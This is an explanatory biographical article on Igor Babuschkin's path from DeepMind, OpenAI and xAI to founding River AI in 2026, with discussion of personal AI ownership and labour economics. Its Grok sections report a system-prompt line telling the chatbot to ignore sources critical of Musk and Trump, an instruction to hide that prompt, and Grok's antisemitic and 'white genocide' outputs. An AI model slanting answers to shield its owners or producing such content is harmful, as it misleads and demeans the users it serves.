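# Igor Babuschkin's founding of River AI

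## Who Igor Babuschkin is and what was founded

River AI is an artificial intelligence company in Palo Alto, California. Igor Babuschkin, a machine-learning researcher who worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI before helping Elon Musk start the AI company xAI, announced it in June 2026. River says it wants people to own AI systems that learn from their work and preferences, which it calls personal AI. Its first product, the River API, is a service that lets developers train and run AI models released by other organisations. According to The Next Web's *River AI raised $1.1bn to let companies train and keep their own* (2026), the company is also building hardware to keep a personal AI close to its user.

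### Some terms

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more of it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies that run models for customers usually charge by the token. River charges this way for both training and use.

The maker of a closed model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, keeps the weights, and customers can use the model only through the maker's service. The maker can alter the model, raise the price or withdraw it. Anyone can download, run and retrain the weights of an open-weight model, subject to its licence. River's proposal depends on open-weight models, since a customer can hardly own a model whose weights somebody else keeps. The usual way to adapt an open-weight model is fine-tuning, which means training it further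 on a narrower task or body of data.

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals that somebody intends it to pursue. It matters whose goals those are, because the developer, the user and the wider public may all want different things from the same system. In a statement carried by CNA, Babuschkin said he wanted people to feel that an AI system serves them and not the laboratory behind it.

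### From physics to DeepMind

Babuschkin came to machine learning from physics, and some of his publications reflect this. His page on dblp, an open computer science bibliography, lists him as one of many contributors to SunPy, a software package for solar physics, and as third of four authors on a 2017 paper about Everware, a toolkit for reproducible science.

By then Babuschkin had already written a program that drew more attention, an open-source version of WaveNet. WaveNet is a neural network that generates speech and other sound, which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, described in September 2016. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates Babuschkin's project to 12 September 2016. By December 2024, more than 5,400 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it and nearly 1,300 had made their own copies.

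Fourteen months after that date, he was third of 22 co-authors on DeepMind's own follow-up, a faster version of the speech system called Parallel WaveNet, so he had joined DeepMind by late 2017. He was also third of five authors on a 2018 paper describing a system that learned to produce images by writing small drawing programs. It combined generative modelling and reinforcement learning, the two subjects that CNA gives for his years at DeepMind. Generative modelling is the training of models that produce new sounds, images or text. In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts receive scores, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

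### AlphaStar

The best-known project of this period was AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other in real time, and each sees only what is near their own units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that there are about 10<sup>26</sup> possible choices at each step. A ten-minute game takes thousands of actions, and the win or loss comes only at the end.

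The team trained AlphaStar in two stages. They first trained a neural network on recorded human games to predict the player's next action. This imitation alone produced a program that ranked above 84% of human players. The team then used reinforcement learning, having the program play against other versions of itself and adjusting its weights so that it won more often.

The second stage depended heavily on the first. A program that has learned to fight well with ground troops will handle aircraft badly at first and lose, so trial and error pushes it back to ground troops long before it learns to use aircraft well. The researchers therefore started reinforcement learning from the imitating program, rewarded it for following strategies taken from human games, and penalised it for straying too far from human play. In a simplified test on one map, reinforcement learning reached a rating of 149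 without any human data and 1,540 with it. The game's own "very easy" computer opponent scores 418 on the same scale.

Self-play can also make a program forget how to beat its older versions. Strategy A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A, so a program that trains only against its latest version can go round in circles. In the same simplified setting, plain self-play produced a program that won only 46% of its games against whichever past version was hardest for it to beat. Mixing past versions into the training raised that to 71%, with almost no change in overall rating. River also faces the problem of learning new things without losing old ones, because it wants its systems to keep learning from their owners.

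The team built a league of twelve programs for the full system. Three main players, one for each of the game's three factions, trained against saved copies of the whole league. Three more trained only against the main players to expose their weaknesses, and the other six trained to find weaknesses in the league as a whole. Each of the twelve used 32 of Google's specialised AI chips for 44 days, and the league accumulated almost 900 distinct players.

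AlphaStar then played on the game's public server under an anonymous account, with a cap on how fast it could act. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three factions, and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. The final version's ratings are based on 30 games per faction, added to the rating of an earlier version. Vinyals and colleagues note that the matches did not measure how well a person could exploit the program by playing it repeatedly.

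Babuschkin is second of the 42 authors, and the paper lists him among 20 who contributed equally. He was a central member of a large team, but his place in the list is not good evidence of a larger role.

River's product addresses an engineering problem that also arose in AlphaStar. In reinforcement learning at this scale, some machines run the model to produce attempts while others use those attempts to update the weights. The weights have changed by the time an attempt reaches the second group, so the model is trained on the behaviour of a slightly older version. Vinyals and colleagues combined several mathematical corrections to deal with this mismatch. The Next Web lists "sampling-training consistency" among the tasks that the River API handles for customers, along with moving weights between machines and supplying computing power on demand. The problem is similar in language models,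 though they add other causes of mismatch.

### AlphaCode

Babuschkin says that AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that wrote programs for programming contests, began as a personal project. The published record is consistent with an early but shared role. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) credits him with work on initial prototypes of code-generating models and with contributions to infrastructure tools. It also credits Yujia Li, David Choi and Junyoung Chung with prototypes, and names Li as project lead and Choi as technical lead. Babuschkin is fourteenth of 26 authors and not one of the 13 joint first authors.

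A contest problem is a page of prose with a few worked examples. Contestants write a program that solves it, and a server runs each entry against hidden tests. AlphaCode used a language model trained first on 715 gigabytes of public code, then fine-tuned on past contest problems and their solutions. Without the fine-tuning, the model could solve very few contest problems. For each new problem, the model generated a very large number of candidate programs. The system discarded those that failed the worked examples, grouped the rest into clusters and submitted at most ten.

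In simulated entries to ten past contests, each with more than 5,000 participants, AlphaCode's average ranking was in the top 54.3%, just below the middle. It also solved 34.2% of a separate set of problems it had not seen in training. Earlier systems had solved roughly 1% to 5% of the problems in older collections.

Part of the work went into improving the scoring. Li and colleagues found that in existing collections of problems, 30% or more of the programs that passed every test were wrong, because there were too few tests. They generated extra tests and reduced the rate to 4% in their own collection. The same problem concerns anyone who trains a model against a score, since training will reward wrong answers that are scored as correct.

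DeepMind announced AlphaCode in February 2022, and the journal *Science* published the paper that December, according to DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022). At the time, GeekWire quoted the researchers on a "massive gap" between AlphaCode and top programmers. That gap has since closed. At the 2025 ICPC, the leading university programming contest, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, The Decoder reported.

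### OpenAI, and DeepMind again

Babuschkin had left for OpenAI before the AlphaCode paper came out. A March 2022 footnote in the paper lists OpenAI as his current employer. Fortune (2023) reported that he spent nearly two years there, and he co-authored an OpenAI paper in July 2021, so he probably joined in 2020 or early 2021.

That July 2021 paper introduced Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code. Babuschkin is 38th of its 58 authors, so he is credited on early code-writing systems from two rival laboratories, though little can be inferred from this about what he did. The Codex paper dealt mostly with short, simple programming tasks, and Li and colleagues report that a stripped-down version of AlphaCode performed about as well as Codex.

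Two papers with shorter author lists show more of his interests at OpenAI. He is third of ten authors on a paper about tuning large neural networks, which appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021. Before training starts, engineers must choose settings such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. Bad choices can ruin a run, and testing many choices on the largest models costs too much. The paper describes a way to find good settings on a small model and use them on a large one without further search. It is the clearest published evidence of Babuschkin's work on large-scale training at OpenAI.

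The other paper, from 2022, is about formal mathematics, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Babuschkin is the fifth of its six authors. A language model searched for proofs, trained on the ones it found, and then attempted more difficult statements. This loop resembles the second stage of AlphaStar, except that a language model replaces the game-player and a proof checker replaces the match result.

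In these projects, the researchers could score enormous numbers of attempts automatically, because a StarCraft game has a winner, a contest server runs hidden tests, and a proof checker accepts or rejects each proof. Some of River's business customers will have tasks like that, but there is no such test for a person's preferences, so a company that wants to train a model on them has to get its scores another way.

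The Next Web and CNA both reported in August 2026 that Babuschkin led large-scale training at OpenAI. Their wording is so similar that it probably comes from River itself. LLMpeople's *Igor Babuschkin*, an entry in a public directory of AI researchers, links him to the technical report on GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in March 2023, but does not describe his part in it. The claim that he led the training may well be right, but the papers cannot confirm it because their author lists show that he worked on the subject and seldom show who was in charge.

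He then returned to DeepMind for less than a year. He was still at OpenAI around March 2022, and in late February 2023 Reuters' *Elon Musk recruits team to develop OpenAI's ChatGPT rival* (2023), relaying a report by The Information, described him as a researcher who had recently left DeepMind. Musk was by then recruiting him for a new laboratory, which became xAI. Fortune's list of xAI staff from November 2023 includes Babuschkin, Manuel Kroiss, Toby Pohlen and Yuhuai Wu, who all co-wrote the 2019 AlphaStar paper.

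## From xAI to an investment firm, 2023 to early 2026

### The start of xAI

Musk announced xAI on 12 July 2023, four months after incorporating it in Nevada. Its stated mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe". Musk also promised a "maximally truth-seeking" AI and argued that a politically correct one would be dangerous. The company's website listed twelve men, including Musk, most of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind, according to *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023). Babuschkin was one of the twelve and became chief engineer.

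Safety was part of the case for xAI. Musk accused the established AI companies of excessive censorship and lax safety standards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Co-founder Babuschkin Departs To Launch AI Safety Investment Firm*. xAI took on an adviser, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a group that warns that AI could threaten human existence. Musk had also signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked developers to pause training powerful models. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and former OpenAI board member, told Metz and McBride that he was wary of anyone who signed a call for a six-month pause while trying to speed up their own work.

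xAI began as a public-benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to some public purpose alongside profit. It had dropped that status by May 2024.

### Babuschkin's work

Babuschkin gave the fullest account of his time at xAI in a farewell post in August 2025. According to Verdict, he wrote that he had created "many of the foundational tools" for launching and managing training jobs, and that he later oversaw engineering across infrastructure, product and applied AI. A training job for a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. The tools divide the work among the machines, save checkpoints (copies of the model's weights) and restart the job from the last checkpoint when something breaks. This is the part of his xAI career most relevant to River, because the company's first product offers outside developers this kind of service.

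He also pointed to his role in building Colossus, xAI's supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee. It consists of GPUs, chips that can do many calculations at once and that AI companies use for training. Musk wrote in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *xAI Colossus supercomputer with 100K H100 GPUs comes online* that the first 100,000 GPUs came online 122 days after the project started. They came online around the beginning of September 2024. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, others had told the company to expect the work to take 24 months, and it then doubled the machine to 200,000 GPUs in another 92 days.

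The chipmaker Nvidia gave the same 122 days in a press release carried by IT-Online. Nvidia supplied the chips and shared credit for the construction, so it isn't a neutral source. A better source for the size is SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows AI chips and data centres. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) put the site at roughly 200,000 GPUs of the original generation and about 30,000 newer ones in *xAI's Colossus 2*. They called it the largest fully operational single cluster in the world, leaving aside Google, which trains models across several data centres. They also repeated the figure of 122 days, which Babuschkin rounded to 120 in his post.

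Fortune (2024) reported concern in Memphis at how quickly city officials had agreed to the project. It also reported the local utility's estimates that the project would need up to 150 megawatts of power and a million gallons of cooling water a day. xAI brought in gas-burning generators for the power it could not yet get from the grid. Environmental groups said it was running them without the necessary permits, and the county health department did not grant an air permit until July 2025.

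xAI used Colossus to train Grok, the family of language models behind its chatbot of the same name. The company released the first version in November 2023, and in March 2024 it released the weights of Grok-1 for anyone to download. Babuschkin had therefore already helped run a company that published an open-weight model, though most of xAI's business depended on closed models.

Grok 3 followed in February 2025. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who judged Grok 3's reasoning to be around the level of OpenAI's strongest models at the time and slightly better than that of rivals from DeepSeek and Google. He found this remarkable for a team that had started from nothing about a year earlier. This was one expert's impression soon after release, but it suggests that the engineering Babuschkin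 oversaw had worked. Within days of the release, Babuschkin publicly defended how xAI had handled a problem with Grok 3.

### The February 2025 change to Grok's instructions

The operator of a chatbot usually gives the model a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The operator can change the prompt in minutes because doing so doesn't require retraining the model. A single added line can alter the answers that every user gets.

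The first problem that February, which did not come from the prompt, was that Grok 3 named Donald Trump and, in some conversations, Musk when users asked who deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin called this a "really terrible and bad failure". The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that xAI then added an instruction that stopped Grok from answering such questions, and promised a permanent fix once it had found the cause.

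Users then noticed another new line in the system prompt that instructed Grok to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Trump spreading misinformation. This was awkward for xAI, which had promised maximum truth-seeking, because the line protected its owner and a president allied with him.

Babuschkin confirmed the change on X and explained it over the following day. He said an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had made it without asking anyone for confirmation. According to eWeek, he also said that the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the change would help, and that the code reviewers had missed it. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. In his view, the system had worked as it should, because xAI had left its prompts open for users to inspect.

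Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, responded by asking whether people at the company could really change the system prompt without review, VentureBeat reported. Javi Soto, an OpenAI engineer, accused xAI's management of publicly shifting blame onto an employee. The Decoder pointed out that the prompt told Grok never to display it, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of openness. Babuschkin answered that the instruction was meant only to keep the prompt from appearing in replies by accident.

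Babuschkin's account is consistent if xAI had a review step and the reviewers did it badly. That only partly answers De Kraker, because reviewers had let through a politically loaded instruction about the company's owner. As head of engineering, Babuschkin presumably had some responsibility for the process that failed. He was right, though, that users caught the change because they could read the prompt, which few AI companies allowed.

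Reading the prompt is a limited safeguard. In April 2025, The Decoder asked Grok 2 and Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation on X. Both had previously named Musk and Trump, but now they answered that the question was difficult and inconclusive, even when the reporter rephrased it. The Decoder took this consistency as a sign of deliberate modification, which is plausible, but the answers alone cannot show what changed. xAI could have edited the instructions, trained the model further or altered the search results it receives, and users would see only the first of these in a published prompt. River's argument for ownership addresses this sort of dependence, in which one company can change a system that many people use and leave them to guess what it did.

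### The outputs of May and July 2025

For several hours in May 2025, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to users who had asked about something else. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, as it had after an incident in February, and began to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* compared the two incidents and noted that people had been asking since soon after Grok's launch whether Musk or his lieutenants were meddling with its answers for political reasons.

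The worst outputs came on 8 July, when Grok called itself "MechaHitler", praised Adolf Hitler and produced other antisemitic posts in replies to users on X. Musk had complained that Grok's answers were too liberal, and four days before the posts he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. Critics saw the posts as a result of xAI's attempt to change those answers.

xAI apologised and gave a more technical cause. It said that an update to the software around the language model, active for about 16 hours, had made Grok liable to echo extremist posts by X users. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with what users asked of it. These explanations do not rule out the critics' view, since a company that loosens a chatbot's instructions to make it less cautious can also make it easier to provoke. Nothing public shows whether Babuschkin had any part in the changes of May or July.

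X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, resigned the day after the July outputs without mentioning them. By August xAI faced further criticism over a new feature that let users generate nude videos of public figures. The Decoder's *A conversation with Max Tegmark inspired AI co-founder Igor Babuschkin shift* reported that safety researchers also objected to xAI not publishing system cards, the documents in which other leading developers describe how they tested a model for dangerous behaviour.

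### Leaving xAI

Babuschkin announced on 13 August 2025 that he had worked his last day at xAI. SiliconANGLE's *Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Elon Musk’s xAI, is leaving the company* (2025) quotes much of his post, in which he wrote warmly about the company and Musk. He recalled that he and Musk had talked for hours about AI when they first met and agreed that a company with a different kind of mission was needed. Babuschkin, the child of Russian immigrants, wrote that building AI that advances humanity had been his lifelong dream. Musk replied, "We wouldn't be here without you."

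Babuschkin said he left because he wanted to work on AI that is safe and beneficial to humanity. He traced this to a dinner with Max Tegmark, a physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Tegmark showed him a photograph of his own two young sons and asked how people could build AI safely enough for children like them to flourish. Babuschkin said the conversation affected him deeply. He was still optimistic about the technology, and wrote that "the singularity is near, but humanity's future is bright!" The singularity refers to the point at which AI progress becomes so fast that nobody can predict what follows.

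The Decoder suggested that internal tensions and ethical concerns might have played a part in Babuschkin's exit, but acknowledged that he drew no link between it and the Grok scandals. The suggestion rests on timing, which is weak evidence because Grok caused a public scandal every two or three months in 2025, so almost any departure that year would have come soon after one. His friendly farewell is also weak evidence against such tensions or concerns, because people who leave a company seldom attack it in public, especially when they plan to raise money and recruit in the same industry. His stated reason may well be the true one, and no public account from inside xAI contradicts it.

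### Babuschkin Ventures

His next project was an investment firm, Babuschkin Ventures. He said it would support AI safety research and back startups building "AI and agentic systems that advance humanity and unlock the mysteries of our universe". This remit was so broad that the firm could invest heavily in making AI systems more capable and spend very little on safety research, such as ways to test or restrain them.

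Little is public about what the firm did next. Outlook Business reported at the time, in *Igor Babuschkin Quits Elon Musk’s xAI to Launch AI-Safety-Focused Venture Capital Firm*, that observers were waiting for details of its partners, focus and portfolio. No named investment or fund size appears to have become public since then. Babuschkin Ventures may have invested privately, as small firms often do, but the public record shows only its stated intentions and no contribution to safety research. Ten months after announcing the firm, Babuschkin announced River, which is closer to the startups he had talked of funding than to a safety research programme.

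### The upheaval at xAI

xAI changed a great deal after he left. It had already absorbed X in March 2025, and on 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired it. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

Musk's stated reason for the merger was computing in orbit, where satellites would have near-constant sunlight for power. Fortune (2026) observed that the announcement did not mention Grok, although some countries had recently blocked the chatbot for producing sexualised deepfakes of women. Money probably mattered too. xAI made an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, and the merger let it draw on the finances of a much larger company.

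Fortune (2026) reported that six of xAI's twelve founders had left by 11 February 2026. Kyle Kosic moved to OpenAI in mid-2024, and Christian Szegedy left in February 2025, six months before Babuschkin. Greg Yang left in January 2026 for health reasons. Yuhuai Wu and Jimmy Ba left in February. Researchers often move between AI companies, but losing half of a founding team in under three years is still a lot.

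On 12 March, the day Guodong Zhang announced his exit, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up". Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) linked the pledge to uncertainty over the departures. By the end of the month, all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left.

The remark is awkward for Babuschkin, who had overseen much of the engineering and whom Musk had thanked generously seven months before. But it is weak evidence about the quality of his work, because Musk did not say which foundations were wrong and had reason to present the exits as part of a plan. The Memphis cluster, at least, has kept its value. The company now also rents out computing power there, to customers including Anthropic, a competitor.

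Former xAI staff were already starting companies before SpaceX bought xAI. Former xAI researchers Eric Zelikman and Yuchen He helped found Humans& with people from Anthropic, Google and Stanford. The company, which wants to build AI that helps people work together, raised $480 million in January 2026. Babuschkin had left xAI almost six months before the purchase, so the merger cannot explain his departure. The upheaval may have made it easier for him to hire former colleagues, some of whom later joined him at River.

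## The founding, April to June 2026

### From incorporation to announcement

River AI became a Nevada company on 20 April 2026, eight months after Babuschkin left xAI, according to The Next Web. He announced the company on 10 June, after the press had found out about it.

On 14 May, Forbes' *xAI Cofounder Igor Babuschkin In Talks To Raise Up To $1 Billion* (2026) cited several unnamed people familiar with the deal. They said he was seeking up to $1 billion at a valuation of up to $5 billion, and that the venture capital firm General Catalyst was in talks to lead the investment. Babuschkin also planned to invest up to $100 million of his own money. If both his investment and the valuation reached their maximums, that would buy about 2% of the company, on top of any shares he held as founder. He and General Catalyst did not respond to Forbes, which could not say what River would work on.

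These were upper limits and the deal could still change, but the sources were well informed. That August, General Catalyst and the investment company AMP PBC led a $1.1 billion round (Axios, 2026). River did not disclose a valuation. The Next Web repeated Babuschkin's plan to invest his own money but gave no final sum.

Some secondary accounts confuse the dates. Miller (2026), in *River AI Aims to Redefine Personal AI Ownership*, wrote on 10 June that the company had "emerged on April 20", but that was the date of incorporation, seven weeks before the announcement. Other accounts wrongly put the incorporation in 2025. By contrast, The Next Web described River as roughly four months old in August 2026, and SourceForge, a software directory, gives 2026 as its founding year.

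River set out its reasoning in a launch essay, *Introducing River AI*. The essay's main ideas were public on 10 June, whether or not the full text was, because Miller's article describes a company that lets people shape their own AI systems and align them with their personal values. It is less clear when the River API opened. Developers were using it by 11 August, when Babuschkin mentioned feedback from early users in General Catalyst's interview *Own Your AI Experience* (2026). The API may have opened with the announcement or some weeks later, so the June launch is better evidence of a company and a plan than of a working product.

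The interviewer was Hemant Taneja, General Catalyst's chief executive, who had just invested in River and did not press Babuschkin hard. Babuschkin said he started the company because his work on Grok had convinced him that AI would change the world while a few large companies owned and controlled it. He asked what would happen to everyone else "if they can't have full control of their AI experience". When he left xAI, he had instead emphasized making AI safe, which is compatible with spreading control of AI but is a different project. The published interview mentions neither safety research nor his investment firm.

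### The founding team

The other four members of the founding team were the engineers Ievgen and Dima Soboliev; Vincent Stark, who had worked in product safety; and the lawyer Lily Lim. According to Verdict, the team included former xAI and Tesla staff.

The Sobolievs are twin brothers from Ukraine who worked at xAI. In 2025, The Information reported that X had laid off half of the engineers who ran its systems for fighting spam, influence campaigns and illegal content. That team had more than 100 people before Musk bought the company in 2022 and fewer than 20 just before these layoffs. Musk wanted Grok to take over as much of X's engineering as possible, including the software that recommends posts and targets advertisements, and he put the twins in charge of the change.

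Two of River's first engineers, who are brothers, had recently managed a project to hand a company's systems to a language model while the company cut staff. The Information attributes the plan to Musk, and its report does not show that the brothers decided on any layoffs. But they had seen up close how an employer can use an AI system it owns, and River says it wants to give people an alternative to that.

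Lim was a rocket scientist at NASA before she became a lawyer. She joined xAI in late 2024 as a specialist in product and privacy law and became its head of legal affairs in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Names Former Rocket Scientist New Legal Affairs Head* (2025). Babuschkin left xAI the same month. Lim did not stay in the post for long. Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s Boring Company, xAI Get In-House Legal Overhaul* describes her successor as xAI's third top lawyer since that summer. Her experience in privacy law is useful to River AI, which hopes to train models on people's private work.

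It is unclear whether any of the other four should be called a co-founder. The Next Web, General Catalyst and the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), which advised the chipmaker AMD on its investment in River, all name Babuschkin as founder and mention no co-founder. Their articles use the word "co-founder" only for his role at xAI. "Member of the founding team" is the safer description of the four.

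### The argument of the launch essay

River begins the essay by predicting that machines will soon do most of the work that people now do for pay, then argues that this need not mean replacing people. An agent could learn from its user and remain under the user's control. Current AI systems are not built for this, so River intends to rebuild the training, models, product and hardware.

The forecast can be reconciled with the claim that machines need not replace people if the essay is mainly about who controls the work and earns money from it. A farmer who buys a combine harvester does much less reaping but still sells the grain, while a labourer who reaped for wages loses his job to the machine. River wants people to be in the farmer's position when agents arrive.

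This requires the agent to learn from its user and the user to control it. Learning makes the agent good at that person's work, and control lets the person decide what it does and for whom. A company can provide either without the other. For example, an employer's assistant might learn a lot from a worker who has no say over its use, or a person might fully control a generic model that has no information about them.

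The SourceForge listing gives River's aim in more detail. Users would own the hardware that runs their AI, the data it learns from and "the intelligence itself". Each part of the planned rebuilding corresponds to something that a user of a closed model lacks:

- **Training.** The large laboratories train one model for everybody. Babuschkin wants a user to be able to say "speak more casually next time" and have the model's weights change accordingly. He told Taneja that this is "not really possible today" but that research could achieve it.
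- **Models.** Ownership requires open weights. Babuschkin also argues that models learn from everything people have written, so their makers should give the weights away.
- **Product.** Few people can write training code, so they would need some simpler way to teach a model.
- **Hardware.** A model that runs on its owner's device does not depend on a provider, and the owner's data can stay at home.

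The case for rebuilding everything at once is weaker than the case for the individual parts. People can already download open-weight models, run the smaller ones on ordinary computers, and give a model written notes about their preferences without changing its weights. River has to show that a model trained on one person improves on these cheaper options enough to justify new hardware and methods. Its own first product is evidence that a company can make progress on training while using other organisations' models.

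### What was on offer and what was promised

In the summer of 2026, River's only product was an API for developers. General Catalyst quotes Babuschkin as saying it is "not yet useful for every individual", because its users need programming skills and large amounts of data. He said that tools for consumers were "in the future" and that the company was concentrating on businesses.

| Part of the plan | Position in August 2026 |
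|---|---|
| Training | The River API, in use by developers |
| Models | Open-weight models from other organisations; River hoped to train its own |
| Product for individuals | Planned |
| Personal hardware | In development |

River was evidently serious about a consumer product, but it was still hiring people to build it. Its job advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Product Development* offered $200,000 to $420,000 a year to engineers who would design, build and launch products for the web and mobile phones, and be responsible for the infrastructure for "a high-scale consumer AI product".

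River depends on others because it has no models of its own. Babuschkin told Taneja that very strong teams in China had driven much of the progress in open-weight models, and that Chinese laboratories might stop releasing their models or restrict them. He also worried that somebody could embed hidden behaviour in the weights. He wants American open-weight models that are much better than the Chinese ones. To explain his confidence, he said that "we've" built the team, data, infrastructure and algorithms from scratch in about two years. River was less than four months old at the time, so he must have meant xAI. His experience there is relevant, though xAI had far more computing power than a new company does.

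The essay is about individuals who keep control of their working lives, but in the summer of 2026 the first customers who could act on it were companies with data and programmers. Verdict reports that River regards giving individuals the same control as a longer-term goal. This order makes commercial sense, since companies can pay and their tasks are easier to score. It also affects the argument about jobs, because many of these companies are employers.

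### The case for owning an AI worker

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), sets out in full the economic worry behind River's essay. It starts from the "resource curse", the theory that countries rich in oil often treat their people badly because the government doesn't need them. A state that lives on taxes has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them healthy, since their work funds it, while a state that lives on oil can neglect them and stay rich.

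Drago and Laine expect advanced AI to have a similar effect on a larger scale. Companies would first stop hiring for junior posts, then replace more senior staff. Once AI does most of the productive work, companies and governments would no longer depend on people for labour or income tax, and would have less reason to invest in them or listen to them. Ordinary incentives would produce this result even if nobody intended it.

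The resource curse is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for oil and mineral wealth to produce dictatorship. Norway is rich in oil and democratic. But the worry about AI need not depend on the analogy. Workers have often won better pay and conditions by threatening to stop work, and that threat is weak if an employer can do without them.

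Part of Drago and Laine's answer is to spread AI widely and build systems that make individuals more productive and serve them. Much of what makes a worker valuable is knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how a particular client likes to be treated or why an old piece of code must not change. An AI company can sell this knowledge if it collects it in one central model, but an employer has to go to the worker if the worker keeps it in their own model. Drago and Laine later founded Workshop Labs to pursue this idea, so they have a commercial interest in it, as Babuschkin does.

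Babuschkin similarly argues that companies should train their own models. He told Taneja that a company that lets the large laboratories train on its data is "giving away a lot of what makes their business work". If he is right, employees have the same reason to be cautious about letting their emails, code and decisions train a model that belongs to their employer.

### Objections to the ownership argument

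The most immediate difficulty is that the employer may own the agent. American copyright law normally gives employers ownership of what employees create as part of their jobs, and employment contracts often go further. The client files, messages and code that would teach an agent to do someone's job usually belong to the employer too, so an employee who copied them into a personal model might well be breaking their contract. Freelancers, sole traders and owners of small firms are in a better position, but most people in rich countries work for somebody else.

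River's first product does not change this. The customer, which may be a company, owns the trained model. Babuschkin said such a customer might want something "small, cheap to run, and reliable that solves the task every time". A company with a model like that needs fewer people to do the task. The company decides what happens to those workers, and it may move them to other work or grow fast enough to keep them all.

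Another difficulty is that an agent may come to need its teacher less, because each correction a worker makes can become training data that makes the next one less likely. An agent that needs help with one decision in five leaves a person with a job, but if it needs help with one in a thousand, a single supervisor can oversee the agents of many former colleagues. Continual learning, the ability that River most wants to develop, would speed this up. A defender of River can correctly answer that in some jobs people will still choose the goals, carry legal responsibility and deal with new situations, but that work would need fewer supervisors and does not guarantee everyone a job.

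Now suppose the worker does own the agent. A bookkeeper who bills $60,000 a year trains one that can do all her work for $3,000 in computing costs. If her clients keep paying the old price, she keeps $57,000 and has most of her time free. But other bookkeepers can train agents too, and some will undercut her to win her clients. Competition pushes the price down towards $3,000, and the clients get most of the benefit. Her income lasts only as long as her agent can do something others can't easily copy, or clients will pay extra for her reputation or signature. The harvester helped the farmer partly because he also owned land, which nobody could copy.

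Babuschkin expects most AI use to run on open models within four or five years, though he said such predictions are very uncertain. He also told Taneja that he could imagine a split in which only large corporations and governments can use "very capable, superintelligent AIs" and everybody else uses open models. Individuals who owned their agents would then be competing with organisations that have much better ones. Ownership would still be worth having, since many tasks do not need the strongest model, but it would not put individuals on an equal footing.

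An agent that learns from someone's work is most valuable to a person with years of experience to teach it. A graduate looking for a first job has very little experience, and will find it harder to get any if experienced workers' agents do the junior tasks.

Ownership therefore protects a worker's income only if the worker has the right to use the data, the agent is hard to copy, and there is still some demand for what the worker adds. The more modest claim, that people are better off owning a capable agent than having none, could still be true.

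### Evidence on assistance and replacement

Studies from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of whether AI is helping workers or replacing them, but most of their data predate agents that could work for long without supervision.

*Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) examined 5,172 customer support workers at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during chats, and the worker decided whether to use them. The researchers compared workers who already had the assistant with those who did not, and found that it raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained the most. The best and most experienced ones became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

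This result is especially relevant to River because the assistant had learned the habits of the company's best workers from past conversations and passed them on to everyone else. The company and the novices gained, but the workers whose skill had made the tool useful gained very little. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond ask whether such workers should be paid for their data. The study supports River's view that ownership of a trained model matters, and it also shows how easily the employer ends up owning it.

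Evidence from Denmark suggests that chatbots had very little early effect on pay. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations in which chatbots seemed likely to matter, including accounting, teaching and software development. The researchers linked the answers to official records of pay and hours and compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who had not. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, but by the end of 2024 the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the researchers could rule out average changes of more than 1%.

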